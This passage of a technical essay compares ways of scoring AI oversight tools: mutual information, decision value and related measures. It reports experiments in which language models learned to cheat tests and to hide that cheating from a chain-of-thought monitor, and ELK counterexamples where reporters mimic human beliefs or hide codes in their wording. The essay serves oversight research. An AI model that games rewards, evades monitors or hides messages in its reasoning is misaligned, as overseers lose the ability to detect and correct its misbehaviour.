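Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, address the related question of how much a reader with limited computing power can learn from data without having a particular question in mind. They consider only programs that run within a set time and choose the one that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. The information in the program is the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure. The remaining information, which the program can't predict, is time-bounded entropy and looks like noise to that reader. The output of a good random-number generator is nearly all time-bounded entropy, even though a short program produced it.

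Finzi and colleagues give an example that resembles the case of the overseer who has the weights. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules of the game alone. The rules and the training method are both short, so in standard theory the finished system contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues say this "is clearly missing the mark", because most of the achievement was working out the consequences of the rules. An overseer who works out the consequences of a model's weights has learned something in the same sense.

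Their theory also conflicts with the chain rule, under which two reports supply the same total information in either order. Language models learn English better from text in its normal order than from reversed text. The order of an audit report could also matter to a human overseer, even though reordering the report doesn't change its mutual information with the state.

Finzi and colleagues report that epiplexity tracks how well neural networks perform on data unlike their training data. Epiplexity accounts for the reader's limits, but they say it doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to a given task. A detailed account of a model's writing style could have high epiplexity but, like Tool A, be useless for deciding whether to release the model.

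### Why random highlights helped

In the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and random ones by 7. The original experiment, reported in Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), used a simple text classifier that labelled 87% of reviews correctly. Eighty online workers saw each version of the display, and each worker judged 20 reviews. We need to know what the comparison group saw to interpret these gains.

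| What people saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The 10-point gain matches the difference between the second and fourth rows, so the comparison group had already seen the model's verdict. People who saw highlights without a verdict did only slightly better than people with no help.

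The random highlights may have made people read more closely, but Lai and Tan's data on how often people followed the verdict suggest a simpler explanation. People followed it 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones, and Lai and Tan found that both kinds significantly increased trust. Someone who follows an 87%-accurate model a share t of the time, regardless of whether it is right, will have an accuracy of

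0.87 × t + 0.13 × (1 − t).

This gives 71% for the real highlights and 67% for the random ones. The actual figures were 72.5% and about 69%, so following the model more often could explain most of the gain in both cases.

Lai and Tan saw a similar effect when they falsely told people that the model was only 50% accurate. These people still did significantly better than those who saw the verdict with no accuracy figure. When the display added that this meant the model was right "5 out of 10 times", people's accuracy fell by about 7%, to roughly the level of those who saw the verdict alone. Apparently any percentage made the model seem more trustworthy until people understood what it meant.

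Explanations made almost no difference in the sentiment experiment. Even those written by experts had an average effect of zero for both book and beer reviews. This experiment used a different kind of comparison group, which saw the model's confidence as well as its prediction.

Random highlights give an ideal reasoner who already has the review and the verdict no information about whether the review is fake, and they have no value to that reasoner. By Proposition 1, the same is true of the real highlights. Neither mutual information nor the ideal value of information can therefore explain why either kind helped, or why the real ones seemed to help slightly more.

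The real highlights can add usable information, since people may be unable to work out for themselves which words are suspicious. The random highlights add none if the family includes every rule that a participant could have followed. One such rule, copying the verdict every time, would have been right 87% of the time. The random highlights moved people towards a rule that was already available to them. Usable information measures the best that a limited reader could do, and these readers did much worse than that.

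Only the behavioural value includes the 7 points. They reflect better decisions, but they don't show that anyone understood the reviews or the model better. Subtracting them from the 10-point gain leaves about 3 points for the content of the real highlights, and the confidence intervals for the two gains overlap. Lai and Tan did find a statistically significant difference in trust between real and random highlights, so the content probably had some effect.

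The benefit of extra trust also depends on how accurate the model is. If people follow a model 10 percentage points more often without getting better at telling when it is right, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points with a model that is right 87% of the time, stays the same with one that is right half the time, and falls by 4 points with one that is right 30% of the time. An overseer checking for misalignment doesn't yet know how far to trust the system's answers, so they can't count on a display that increases trust to improve their decision.

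## When the overseer does not know which failure to look for

The value of information depends on the payoffs in a particular decision, which is a problem when nobody has thought of the system's flaw. A team that has prepared for flattery and secret loyalties may have no entry in its payoff table for what the next model does. Mutual information doesn't depend on payoffs, so it should do best in this situation.

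### A guarantee for every decision

Its strongest support here is a guarantee that holds whatever the decision turns out to be. Suppose that choosing the wrong action costs the overseer at most B in any state. After seeing a signal V, the overseer could simply treat the most likely state as the true one. If that guess is right, the overseer does as well as someone with perfect information, and if it is wrong, the overseer loses at most B. The chance of a wrong guess is never more than half the remaining entropy in bits, so

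EVPI − VOI(V) ≤ B × H(S|V) / 2.

The formula includes the size of the worst mistake but no list of actions, so an evaluator who has removed nearly all the uncertainty about how a system behaves doesn't need to guess in advance which behaviours will matter.

Removing "nearly all" of the uncertainty is a demanding condition when mistakes cause large losses. In the release decision, B is 200. To guarantee a result within 0.1 of the EVPI, a tool must remove about 99% of the original 0.081 bits of uncertainty, leaving no more than 0.001. Tool B leaves 0.048 bits, so the guarantee allows a shortfall of 4.8. That is almost five times the EVPI, which makes the guarantee useless to the overseer.

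When a tool removes only some of the uncertainty, it matters which part it removes, and mutual information weights each fact by its entropy. Suppose a system has ten harmless traits, each present half the time, and one dangerous trait, present in 1% of systems, all independent. The total uncertainty is 10.08 bits. A tool that reports all the harmless traits and ignores the dangerous one supplies 99.2% of the available bits, while a perfect detector of the dangerous trait supplies 0.8%. If the dangerous trait were present in one system in a thousand, the detector's share would fall to about 0.1%. An overseer who leaves out the payoffs because the danger is unfamiliar therefore ends up favouring tools that report common traits over tools that detect rare dangers.

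Calculating the value of information doesn't require naming every failure. The release decision has a single "misaligned" state, and releasing a misaligned system carries a loss of 200 whether its flaw is familiar or not. But the calculation does require the tool's error rates on flaws that nobody has seen, and those are missing. Suppose half of all misaligned systems have familiar flaws, of which Tool B catches 90%. The other half have unfamiliar flaws, and Tool B flags only 5% of these, the same rate at which it flags aligned systems. It then catches 47.5% of misaligned systems overall. Its all-clear justifies a release only if it catches at least 53%, so its value falls from 0.74 to 0. Its mutual information also falls, from 0.033 to 0.011 bits. An evaluator who had tested Tool B only on familiar flaws would overstate both figures.

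### Doing well across a class of payoffs

Ignorance of the payoffs is easier to deal with than ignorance of the error rates, because an evaluator can ask how a tool performs over a whole range of them. Guo and colleagues propose a way to do this for a yes-or-no state. Let s be 1 if the system is misaligned and 0 if it is not, and let q be the probability of misalignment that the overseer states. For a threshold μ of up to one half, the payoff is

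½ − ½ × (s − μ)/(1 − μ) if q ≤ μ,

½ + ½ × (s − μ)/(1 − μ) if q > μ.

Thresholds above one half use the mirror image. Guo and colleagues call this a V-shaped scoring rule because the best expected payoff, plotted against the probability of misalignment, forms a V with its point at μ, the belief at which the decision-maker switches from one action to the other. In the release decision, μ is 1/201.

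These simple rules are enough to represent every decision about a yes-or-no state. The best expected payoff in any such decision is a curve that bends upwards wherever a different action becomes best, and that curve is a sum of Vs of various sizes plus a straight line. The line adds nothing to the value of a signal, because beliefs average out to the prior. The value of a signal in any decision is therefore a weighted sum of its values at single thresholds. If one signal is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for every decision, which is the Blackwell order again. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies the same test to what a signal adds to the information already in another agent's decisions.

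At a 1% prior, the test shows one crossing between Tools B and C. Both tools are worthless below a threshold of 0.11%. Tool B is worth more between 0.11% and 7.5%, and Tool C is worth more above 7.5%. To justify preferring Tool B, an overseer therefore only has to believe that a bad release does more than about 12 times as much harm as a good release does good, rather than defend a loss of exactly 200. People who otherwise disagree may accept this.

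Guo and colleagues also suggest a single score, the worst-case value:

robust value = minimum over μ of [R_μ(V) − R_μ(∅)],

where R_μ is the best expected payoff under the rule with threshold μ. They let μ run from 0 to 1, and over that full range the score is always zero. At a threshold of 0, the cautious action is never worse than the alternative, so even a signal that reveals the state exactly adds nothing. The score becomes informative only when someone narrows the range. Tool B was worth at least 0.40 for any loss between 50 and 540, and that is its worst-case value over that class of decisions. Tool C's is 0. Choosing the range is a judgement about payoffs, though a much looser one than choosing a number.

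A tool with a higher worst-case value can still be worse than another tool at some thresholds in the range. To claim that one tool is better across the whole range, the evaluator has to compare them at each threshold. The comparison becomes harder when there are several possible failures that call for different responses, because a single threshold no longer describes the decision.

Some economists have narrowed the class of decisions in other ways. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) recounts that restricting attention to investment decisions can produce a complete ranking, in which any two signals can be compared. Kelly's gambler is a simple example, since every signal the gambler could buy can be ranked in bits. The ranking is complete because the class is narrow, and the class doesn't include an overseer deciding whether to release or withhold one system.

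*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which compares the beliefs people form with AI help, argues for leaving some pairs of information sources unranked. Doctors who start treatment at different levels of risk can rightly prefer different sources. The paper concludes that when neither source dominates, there is "no context-free ranking" of the two.

### Shannon's order suits people who can recode the state

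Shannon himself proposed a partial ranking in 1958, which is different from ranking signals by their bits. Write a signal as a table C that gives the probability of each reading in each state. In the Blackwell order, C beats any garbling of it, C′ = M × C. Shannon's order also lets people recode the state before it enters the channel:

C′ = M × C × N.

Shannon's comparison of channels is natural for a telephone line, where the sender chooses which sound stands for which message. It also ranks more pairs of channels than the Blackwell order does. In *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, Lämmel and Shikhman (2019) asked which decision-makers it suits.

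One of their examples, from Rauh and colleagues, can be restated as two fault detectors. Half of all systems are faulty. The first detector misses a tenth of the faults but never raises a false alarm. The second catches every fault but raises a false alarm for a tenth of the sound systems. A correct call is worth 2 for a faulty system and 1 for a sound one. The first detector averages 1.40 and the second 1.45, because a missed fault loses more value than a false alarm. In Shannon's order the two are equivalent, since swapping "faulty" and "sound" at the input turns one into the other. They also provide the same mutual information, about 0.76 bits.

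Lämmel and Shikhman prove that no smaller group of decision-makers, whatever their payoffs, makes "at least as useful to everyone in the group" agree with Shannon's order. Their proof covers particular sizes of table, including two states with two readings, and they explain how to pad other tables to fit.

Lämmel and Shikhman get a match by changing both sides of the comparison. The order now allows people to choose at random among several coding schemes, and the decision-makers may recode the state in the same way before they react to the reading. One channel is then at least as useful as another for every set of payoffs exactly when it ranks at least as high in the order. Lämmel and Shikhman leave open whether a similar result holds without the random choice.

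An engineer who designs both ends of a communication system has these powers, but an overseer doesn't, because the AI system's state is already fixed when the overseer examines it. If a detector recognises sound systems more reliably than faulty ones, the overseer can't present the faulty ones to it as sound.

The rankings differ in how many pairs they leave undecided and in whom they suit:

| Ranking | Whom it suits | Pairs left unranked | Tools B and C at a 1% prior |
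|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell order | Everyone | Most | Unranked |
| Shannon's order with random coding | People who can recode the state | Fewer | Unranked |
| Better at every threshold in a range | People whose threshold lies in the range | Pairs that cross within it | B is better from 0.11% to 7.5% |
| Mutual information | People paid by the logarithmic score | None | C is better |
| Value in one decision | People facing that decision | None, apart from ties | B is better at a loss of 200 |

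Shannon's order doesn't rank Tools B and C against each other because neither tool's output can be recoded to match the other's. Recoding can't remove Tool B's false alarms without removing all its flags, and it can't give Tool C's readings the 85-point gap between misaligned and aligned systems that Tool B's flags have.

### How the prior changes what there is to gain

An overseer who fears an unnamed failure is also unsure how likely it is. The release decision shows how differently the two measures respond to that probability:

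| Chance of misalignment | Best choice without a signal | EVPI | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| 0.5% | Withhold | 0.995 | 0.045 |
| 1% | Withhold | 0.99 | 0.081 |
| 10% | Withhold | 0.90 | 0.469 |
| 50% | Withhold | 0.50 | 1 |

Let p be the chance of misalignment. When p is below 1/201, the overseer releases by default. Perfect information would prevent a loss of 200 in a share p of cases, so the EVPI is 200p and rises with p. When p is above 1/201, the overseer withholds by default. Perfect information would let them release the aligned systems, so the EVPI is 1 − p and falls as p rises. The EVPI peaks at the threshold, where releasing and withholding have the same expected value and either default falls furthest short of perfect information.

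Entropy is highest when both answers are equally likely. EVPI would peak there too only if the threshold were 50%, which would require a bad release to lose exactly as much as a good one gains. Here, as the probability rises from 0.5% to 50%, entropy rises 22-fold while the EVPI halves. Someone who funds research by the number of bits at stake will favour questions with even odds, although the most valuable question here has an answer that is 99.5% certain.

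Near the threshold, even knowing the base rate is useful. Suppose the overseer thinks the chance of misalignment is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The average is 0.55%, so the overseer withholds the system. If research on other systems shows that 0.1% is right, releasing becomes worth 0.80 on average. If it shows that 1% is right, the overseer still withholds. The research is therefore worth 0.40 on average before anyone examines the system itself, although it provides only 0.003 bits about whether that system is misaligned.

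### What the system knows and the overseer doesn't

Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, asked what an overseer would have to know to catch failures that no one has specified. His problem of informed oversight concerns a system that acts on facts its overseer lacks. Suppose a developer wants a system to create original art, but it copies an obscure painting. An overseer who doesn't recognise the painting will reward the copy. To avoid this, the overseer has to learn the relevant facts that the system has, but doesn't have to understand every part of the system. A linear regression is easy to oversee because it probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though few people could choose its coefficients by hand.

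This standard doesn't mention any particular failure, and it can be written in the terms used so far. Let K be what the system knows, W what the overseer knows, and S the facts that determine whether an action is good. The overseer is fully informed, relative to the system, if

I(S;K|W) = 0.

If the gap is zero, K adds no bits and would not improve any decision about S, whatever the payoffs. If the gap is above zero, its size in bits does not determine its value, because the missing bits may be trivial or decisive. The gap for a real overseer also has to be measured in usable information, because an ideal reasoner with the system's weights could work out K without help.

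Christiano calls some of the missing facts inaccessible. A fact is accessible if the overseer can check it, or if the simplest model that predicts checkable facts would also output it. For example, a company can check what its bank statement will show, but whether it controls the money may be inaccessible if someone has tampered with the statement. Training rewards answers that pass the overseer's checks, and on questions about inaccessible facts, a merely convincing answer can pass as easily as an honest one.

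*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this into a specific problem. A developer trains a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The image then looks fine, but the model may represent the tampering internally because that helps it predict the image. The task is to train a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions about what is really happening.

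*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would infer from the limited evidence. The two would do equally well on every case that people can check. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. An overseer who solved this problem could ask a general question, such as whether anything had interfered with the cameras, without needing a list of the ways to interfere.

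In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Several of these counterexamples are, in effect, objections to scoring reports by how much information they contain.

One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers vary. Suppose a camera shows a diamond on its pedestal, but in some cases a thief has taken it and faked the image. The human simulator always answers that the diamond is there, while the direct translator's answers differ between the real and the faked cases. Rewarding variety therefore favors the direct translator over the human simulator, but it also favors a reporter that uses the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the image. If 1% of the images are faked, a truthful yes-or-no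 answer has 0.081 bits of entropy. An arbitrary answer that is "yes" half the time has 1 bit, but that bit is information about the model's internal state, not about the diamond.

Other entrants rewarded reports that helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the first model's internal state. A reporter could score well by hiding a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. The center points out that such a code could carry more information than true answers, unless the true answers already have maximum entropy. Entrants tried to prevent this by removing variations in wording and requiring answers to be consistent with one another. But the reporter could still encode some information in details that the observations don't settle, including whether tampering has occurred.

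A third approach, which resembled rate–distortion theory, compressed the model's internal state as far as possible while keeping enough to answer many questions. The hope was that too little information would remain to work out what a person would believe. The counterexample is a compressor that first works out what a person would believe and then encodes only that. Its code needs fewer bits than an honest summary because it discards everything that would mean nothing to the person, but it reproduces the person's mistakes. The center says it isn't clear that anyone could compute such a code in practice.

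These counterexamples show only what training might produce. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports encouraging results on a narrower version of the problem. The method shows a model a question with several candidate answers and reads from its internal states which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 70% to 87% on items the models knew and 28% to 40% on items they didn't, compared with 25% by chance. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and fell to the level of unknown items when researchers had removed the knowledge. An overseer can use this method to tell whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't know it, but must first think of the question and include the right answer among the candidates.

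### When the system can affect the signal

Every figure for Tools B and C relies on error rates from past cases. Unlike a coin, which can't affect what a witness reports about it, a system may affect the signals that an overseer reads, even without any intention to deceive. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball and looked as if it was grasping it.

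Lang and Forré suggest crediting the feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval shows that grasping is good. In their model, an evaluator scores what they see by adding up the features they believe are present, each multiplied by how much they like it:

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature) × (value of feature).

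With enough varied observations and a correct account of the evaluator's beliefs, a developer can solve for the values. But if nothing the evaluator sees ever makes them believe a feature is present, that feature's term is always zero, and the feedback is consistent with any value for it. This can happen with a failure that nobody has ever thought they were seeing. The developer then needs another assumption about what people value.

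An overseer who relies on outdated error rates can do worse than one with no tool. Suppose Tool B caught 90% of misaligned systems in past tests but catches only 40% of those now under review, because they behave differently in ways that affect its readings. Out of 10,000 systems, the overseer releases 9,405 aligned ones and 60 misaligned ones. The payoff is 9,405 − 12,000 = −2,595, or −0.26 per system, compared with 0 for withholding everything. Calculations based on the old test results still give a value of 0.74 per system and a mutual information of 0.033 bits. If a misaligned system could produce an all-clear at will, the all-clear would no longer be evidence of alignment, even if the tool had done well in past tests.

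The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the center's plans, concludes from this that we should never assume behaviour we haven't seen resembles behaviour we have. Training has shaped a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but ordinary data hasn't been shaped that way. The center therefore wants to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure from the model's internal workings, without waiting for an example of one.

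The account illustrates the rule with whole numbers. Each number up to 2³⁰, or about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, the usual estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04, which assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The center's kind of estimate starts from a reason to expect an average of zero and adjusts only for the checked numbers, which gives 40/2³⁰, or almost zero. If that expectation is wrong, the estimate is too, and someone has to find the structure that explains the error.

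The center has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of neural network more efficiently than sampling does, when performance is averaged over random choices of the weights. But a trained model's weights are not random, and according to the account, the center doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding the structure in such weights and using it to correct an estimate.

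## What experiments on catching misbehaviour show

The error rates of Tools B and C are fictional. Several research groups have measured real ones by training models to misbehave and counting how often a monitor or an investigator notices. None of their experiments scores the same tool by mutual information, value and rate–distortion, so none shows conclusively which measure is best. But one group tracked both mutual information and monitor accuracy while models learned to cheat. Another compared the potential value of an explanation with what a reader gained from it, and others counted successful audits.

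### How much a monitor can gain from a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually a second model, can read this text and judge whether the first model is misbehaving. Anwar and colleagues derived a limit on how much this reading can improve the monitor's accuracy. Their analysis has four variables:

- X is the prompt.
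- Z is the chain of thought.
- O is the output, such as a piece of code.
- Y is the property the monitor looks for, such as whether the code cheats on a test. It depends only on the output and the prompt.

The uplift δ is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees X and Z, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that sees only X. With information measured in nats,

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y;Z|X)).

The reason is that an ideal monitor picks the most probable value of Y, so its chance of being right is the probability of that value. Reading Z changes the probabilities from p(y|x) to p(y|x,z), and the highest of them can't rise by more than the total change in all of them. Pinsker's inequality limits this total change to at most √(2D), where D is the divergence Σ p(y|x,z) ln(p(y|x,z)/p(y|x)). The average of D over all prompts and chains of thought is I(Y;Z|X), and the average of a square root is never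 more than the square root of the average.

Reading the reasoning can't help if it contains no information about the misbehaviour. When the information is above zero, the limit is loose. Tool B's 0.033 bits are 0.023 nats, so the formula allows an uplift of 21 percentage points. The real uplift is zero, because even a flagged system is probably aligned, so the most accurate verdict is always "aligned". Tool C's uplift is half a percentage point, since its flag is always right. Accuracy treats a missed misaligned system and a false alarm as equally bad, so it measures the value of information under one particular set of payoffs. These payoffs favour Tool C, unlike those in the release decision.

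Anwar and colleagues also calculate the minimum information needed to reach a given accuracy. If misbehaviour occurs half the time, the rate–distortion curve for a fair coin gives a minimum of 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

Measuring I(Y;Z|X) takes examples that someone has labelled as misbehaviour or not. It would be more convenient to measure I(O;Z|X), the information that the reasoning shares with the output, which needs no labels. Because Y depends only on the output and the prompt, the chain rule connects the two:

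I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The last term is whatever the reasoning reveals about the output apart from the misbehaviour. Neither term on the right can be negative, so reasoning that shares no information with the output can't help a monitor detect misbehaviour. But reasoning can share information with the output and still not help. Suppose a model writes programs with four equally likely layouts, and half the programs with each layout cheat. Reasoning that reveals only the layout shares 2 bits with the output but doesn't help a monitor detect cheating. A monitor could detect every cheating program from reasoning that reveals only whether the program cheats, even though that reasoning shares just 1 bit with the output.

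If training only adds text to the reasoning and raises I(O;Z|X), an ideal monitor gets no worse at predicting any property of the output, as measured by the logarithmic score, and gets better at predicting at least one. Blackwell's theorem implies that it gets no worse, because it can recover the old text by deleting the additions. But the overseer may not care about the property that becomes easier to predict, and real training can also delete text.

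Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways. Let π(O|X,Z) be the probabilities of the model's outputs given its reasoning, and q(O|X,Z) the monitor's forecast of them. Let g(Y|X,O) be the correct judgement of an output, and v(Y|X,O) the monitor's judgement. Then

loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)),

where the information gap is the average divergence of q from π, and the elicitation error is the average divergence of v from g. A monitor that can't read French has a large information gap when the reasoning is in French. A monitor that knows exactly what code is coming, but can't recognise it as cheating, has a large elicitation error. Using a copy of the model as its own monitor removes the information gap but not the elicitation error, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the larger problem with current models.

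An overseer could also inspect the output, and an ideal monitor of outputs is always at least as accurate as an ideal monitor of reasoning. A real monitor can be more accurate when it reads the reasoning instead, because the reasoning may contain more usable information. Reading the model's internal activity, L, as well as its reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y;L|X,Z)).

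### Three tasks with a way to cheat

Anwar and colleagues trained models on three tasks in which the reward was easier to get by cheating than by doing the work:

- In the Python task, the model wrote short programs and saw two of the three tests for each one. Passing those two earned the reward, even if the program worked for nothing else.
- In the maths task, the model answered hard questions, and the checker accepted either the right answer or any negative number.
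- In the Lean task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Any statement that compiled earned the reward, whether or not it meant the same as the original.

The researchers made it easier for the models to discover how to cheat. In the Python task, they first trained the model on some examples of cheating, and in the maths task, they hinted that negative answers earned a higher reward. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and the monitor was another model from the same family. The monitor received the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, and gave a yes-or-no verdict.

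The researchers compared several rewards. One was the task reward alone. Another added a bonus whenever the monitor did not flag the reasoning, which put the model under pressure to satisfy the monitor. A third kept that bonus and also rewarded mutual information between the reasoning and the output. For comparison, some runs rewarded only results that were actually correct.

To estimate the mutual information, the researchers had the model make 16 attempts at each prompt. The score for one attempt is

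ln π(o|z,x) − ln[average of π(o|z′,x) over all 16 chains of thought z′].

The score is high when the output is much more probable after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. This is a version of InfoNCE, so its average can't exceed ln 16, or 4 bits. The researchers divided each score by the length of the output, which makes the figures small. Some of the averages are negative, which true mutual information never is, so the figures are useful only for comparing runs.

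| Task | Reward | Mutual information estimate | Monitor accuracy | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Task only | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.7% |
| Python | Task and monitor | 0.004 | 28.5% | 72.0% |
| Python | Task, monitor and mutual information | 0.030 | 88.9% | 11.9% |
| Python | Correct results only | 0.015 | 92.1% | 7.0% |
| Maths | Task only | −0.116 | 31.9% | 99.1% |
| Maths | Task and monitor | −0.160 | 6.4% | 96.9% |
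| Maths | Task, monitor and mutual information | 0.069 | 94.3% | 1.3% |
| Maths | Correct results only | −0.011 | 90.2% | 2.6% |
| Lean | Task only | 0.019 | 16.0% | 85.1% |
| Lean | Task and monitor | 0.023 | 0.8% | 98.4% |
| Lean | Task, monitor and mutual information | 0.059 | 51.2% | 25.8% |
| Lean | Correct results only | 0.019 | 78.7% | 7.2% |

Mutual information worked well as a training reward. In every task, adding it to the monitor's bonus cut misbehaviour by at least 60 percentage points and raised the monitor's accuracy by at least 50 points. Unlike the reference runs, it didn't require anyone to say which results were correct. However, the models solved fewer problems properly than those rewarded only for correct results: 71% against 78% in Python, 19% against 24% in maths and 23% against 34% in Lean. A repeat of the Lean task with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gave similar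 results, with misbehaviour ending at 98% under pressure from the monitor and 18% with the mutual information reward.

The result depends somewhat on the monitor. When the researchers used a Llama model as the monitor for the maths task and tuned its instructions to the known way of cheating, the model being trained stayed mostly honest in two of three runs without the mutual information reward. By the end of the third, it cheated almost all the time. It stayed honest in the runs with the reward.

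Mutual information did much less well as a score for comparing models. It ranked the four maths runs correctly by monitor accuracy. However, two of the Lean runs have the same estimate, 0.019, but their accuracies differ by 63 points. In Python, the run with the lowest estimate has the highest accuracy. An overseer who used mutual information to choose between those models could easily have picked the one that was harder to monitor.

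Accuracy is also a flawed measure of a monitor, because it depends on how common misbehaviour is. The Python model trained on the task reward alone cheated 95.7% of the time, so a monitor that always answered "cheating" would have been more accurate than the real one, which was right 92.5% of the time. In 11 of the 12 rows, always giving the more common verdict would have been right more often than the monitor was. Such a monitor can still be useful. Tool B gives the right verdict on 95% of systems, while calling every system aligned would be right for 99%, yet Tool B is worth 0.74 to the overseer in the release decision. An overseer needs to know a monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate separately to work out what the monitor is worth.

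In some further Python runs without pressure from the monitor, rewarding mutual information generally reduced misses but increased false alarms. Anwar and colleagues argue that misses are the more serious error. They are also more serious in the release decision, but that is a judgement about payoffs and can't be derived from the mutual information estimate.

### Did the proxy get worse?

Anwar and colleagues also checked how closely mutual information and monitor accuracy moved together during training. They smoothed both series, averaged them over several runs and calculated a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if one quantity always rises when the other does.

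| Task | Task and monitor | Task, monitor and mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Maths | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Lean | −0.10 | −0.42 |

The high figures for Python and maths come from runs in which both quantities fell as the model learned to cheat without alerting the monitor. Two quantities that fall over the same period will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other. To allow for this, the researchers also calculated ordinary correlations within stretches of about 500 training steps. These averaged 0.84 for Python and 0.48 for maths, so at least in Python the link was more than a shared long-term trend.

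When the researchers rewarded mutual information, the link nearly disappeared. They take this as a sign that the reward kept the reasoning informative despite the monitor. A less flattering possibility is that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once a model has learned to maximise it. The correlations alone can't tell these apart, because a correlation depends on how much the two quantities vary as well as on how closely they are related. Suppose that

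accuracy = a + b × (mutual information) + noise.

If σ is the spread of the mutual information and τ the spread of the noise, the correlation is

r = bσ / √(b²σ² + τ²).

With b and τ unchanged, an eightfold drop in σ would reduce r from 0.84 to 0.19, the drop seen within short stretches of the Python runs. Mutual information would be as good a guide as before, but it would have little variation left to explain. This could well have happened in Python and maths, where the monitor's accuracy stayed high.

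A narrow spread in accuracy can't explain the Lean results. Accuracy there fell below 1% under pressure from the monitor, so it varied widely, yet mutual information didn't track it. A narrow spread would also pull the correlation towards zero, but the correlation was −0.42. On this task, mutual information was a poor proxy even before anyone used it as a reward.

Other results also point to the less flattering explanation. In Python and Lean, rewarding mutual information produced higher estimates of it than rewarding correct results did, but lower monitor accuracy. The researchers also tried rewarding the model whenever the monitor's verdict was correct. In the maths task, this gave the same accuracy as the mutual information reward, 94%, but an estimate of −0.010 instead of 0.069, so the extra mutual information evidently wasn't about cheating. When the researchers weighted mutual information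 too heavily in a smaller Python model, the model raised its score with degenerate outputs, and the monitor's accuracy fell.

### Trying to game the measure

Copying the output into the reasoning is an obvious way to increase the information they share, so Anwar and colleagues looked for copies. In the Lean task, 53% of the chains of thought contained the whole output after training with the mutual information reward, compared with none after training on correct results. The model seems to have been writing drafts, some of which it later corrected. Deleting the copied passages barely changed the monitor's accuracy, from 51.2% to 51.6%. An ideal reader could have judged a copied output directly, but this monitor apparently made no use of the copies, which suggests elicitation error.

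In a separate stress test, the researchers used the mutual information reward to train a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions. They gave the model an ordinary prompt in some runs. In others, they told it that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, and in a third set they explained the estimator and how to exploit it.

| Prompt | Mutual information estimate | Reasoning with two or more copies of the answer | Explicit gaming |
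|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0509 | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Told what the evaluator likes | 0.0642 | 55.1% | 0.9% |
| Told how to exploit the estimator | 0.0578 | 26.0% | 1.1% |

Another model judged whether the gaming was deliberate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare and made no meaningful difference to the estimates, which may be too generous. Training on the task reward alone, with the ordinary prompt, gave an estimate of 0.0389. Adding the mutual information reward raised it by 0.0120, and telling the model what the evaluator liked raised it by a further 0.0133. The hint therefore affected the estimate at least as much as the mutual information reward did, even though few of the models' attempts looked like deliberate cheating.

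A fourth task, solving simple equations, shows more clearly how the estimate can mislead. The researchers rewarded a small model for getting the right answer while the monitor predicted a wrong one, then added the mutual information reward. In one run, the model stopped working against the monitor and solved nearly every equation. In another, the monitor rejected almost everything and the model did badly, yet this run had by far the highest mutual information estimate. The estimate uses the model's own ability to predict its output from its reasoning, so it includes information that only the model can extract. Anwar and colleagues suggest using the monitor's predictions instead, which would amount to measuring usable information, but they leave the practical difficulties to future work.

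### More features than an ideal reader needs

Guo and colleagues measured value directly in a small alignment audit. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each test comment, they picked one model at random and had it write a continuation. The task was to tell from the comment and its continuation whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0.

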